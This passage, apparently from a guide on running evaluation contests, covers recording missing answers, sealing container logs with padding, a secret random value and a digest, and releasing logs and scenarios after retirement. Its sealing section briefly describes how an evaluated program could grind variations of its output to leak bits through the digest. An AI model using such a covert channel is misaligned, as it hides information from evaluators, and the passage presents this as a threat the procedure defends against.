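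The harness also has to record missing answers separately from wrong ones, as NIST's does, and the evaluators have to read the logs that the teams can't see. Otherwise nobody will investigate a low score caused by a fault in the evaluators' equipment.

### Sealing the logs and releasing them later

Evaluators can read a log only if they have kept it, so they should seal the container's output and not discard it. If they don't want to give the team an encrypted copy, they can give it a digest to check the log against later. The procedure needs some care, because even a sealed file can carry information:

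1. Save the container's output up to a maximum size, and pad shorter files to that size so that the length reveals nothing.
2. Add a long random value that the container has never seen, then compute a digest of the whole file.
3. Give the team the digest immediately, and keep the file and the random value secret.
4. When the scenarios are retired, remove nothing from the file unless it contains private data, and release it with the random value.
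5. Let the team recompute the digest to confirm that nobody has changed the log.

The random value matters because a program could otherwise influence the digest of its own output. To send out 20 bits, it could try about a million (2²⁰) variations of its last line until the digest began with those bits. It can't do this without knowing the random value. If the evaluators have to remove private data before release, an independent auditor can check the original file against the digest.

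The AI Cyber Challenge's *Open Source Archive* is a good example of releasing materials after a contest, though it mainly contains test material and software and doesn't describe a store of sealed logs. It includes the challenges, the competition's server software, the program that computed scores from event logs, and all seven finalists' systems. An outsider can use these to run a finalist's system on a contest challenge and see where it fails.

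The AI for Industry organisers similarly released their evaluation settings so that teams could rerun their programs locally. A rerun can expose a mistake in the control code, but it may not reproduce a fault that depends on the evaluation machine. The containers with slow imports had already worked on the teams' own computers and would presumably work there again. A team would need the original log to find out which steps were slow.

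Evaluators should therefore release the logs as well as the scenarios, and announce the release date before the contest. If they plan to reuse the scenarios indefinitely, they can retire a few each year and release the matching parts of the logs. This requires the harness to save a separate log for each scenario from the beginning.
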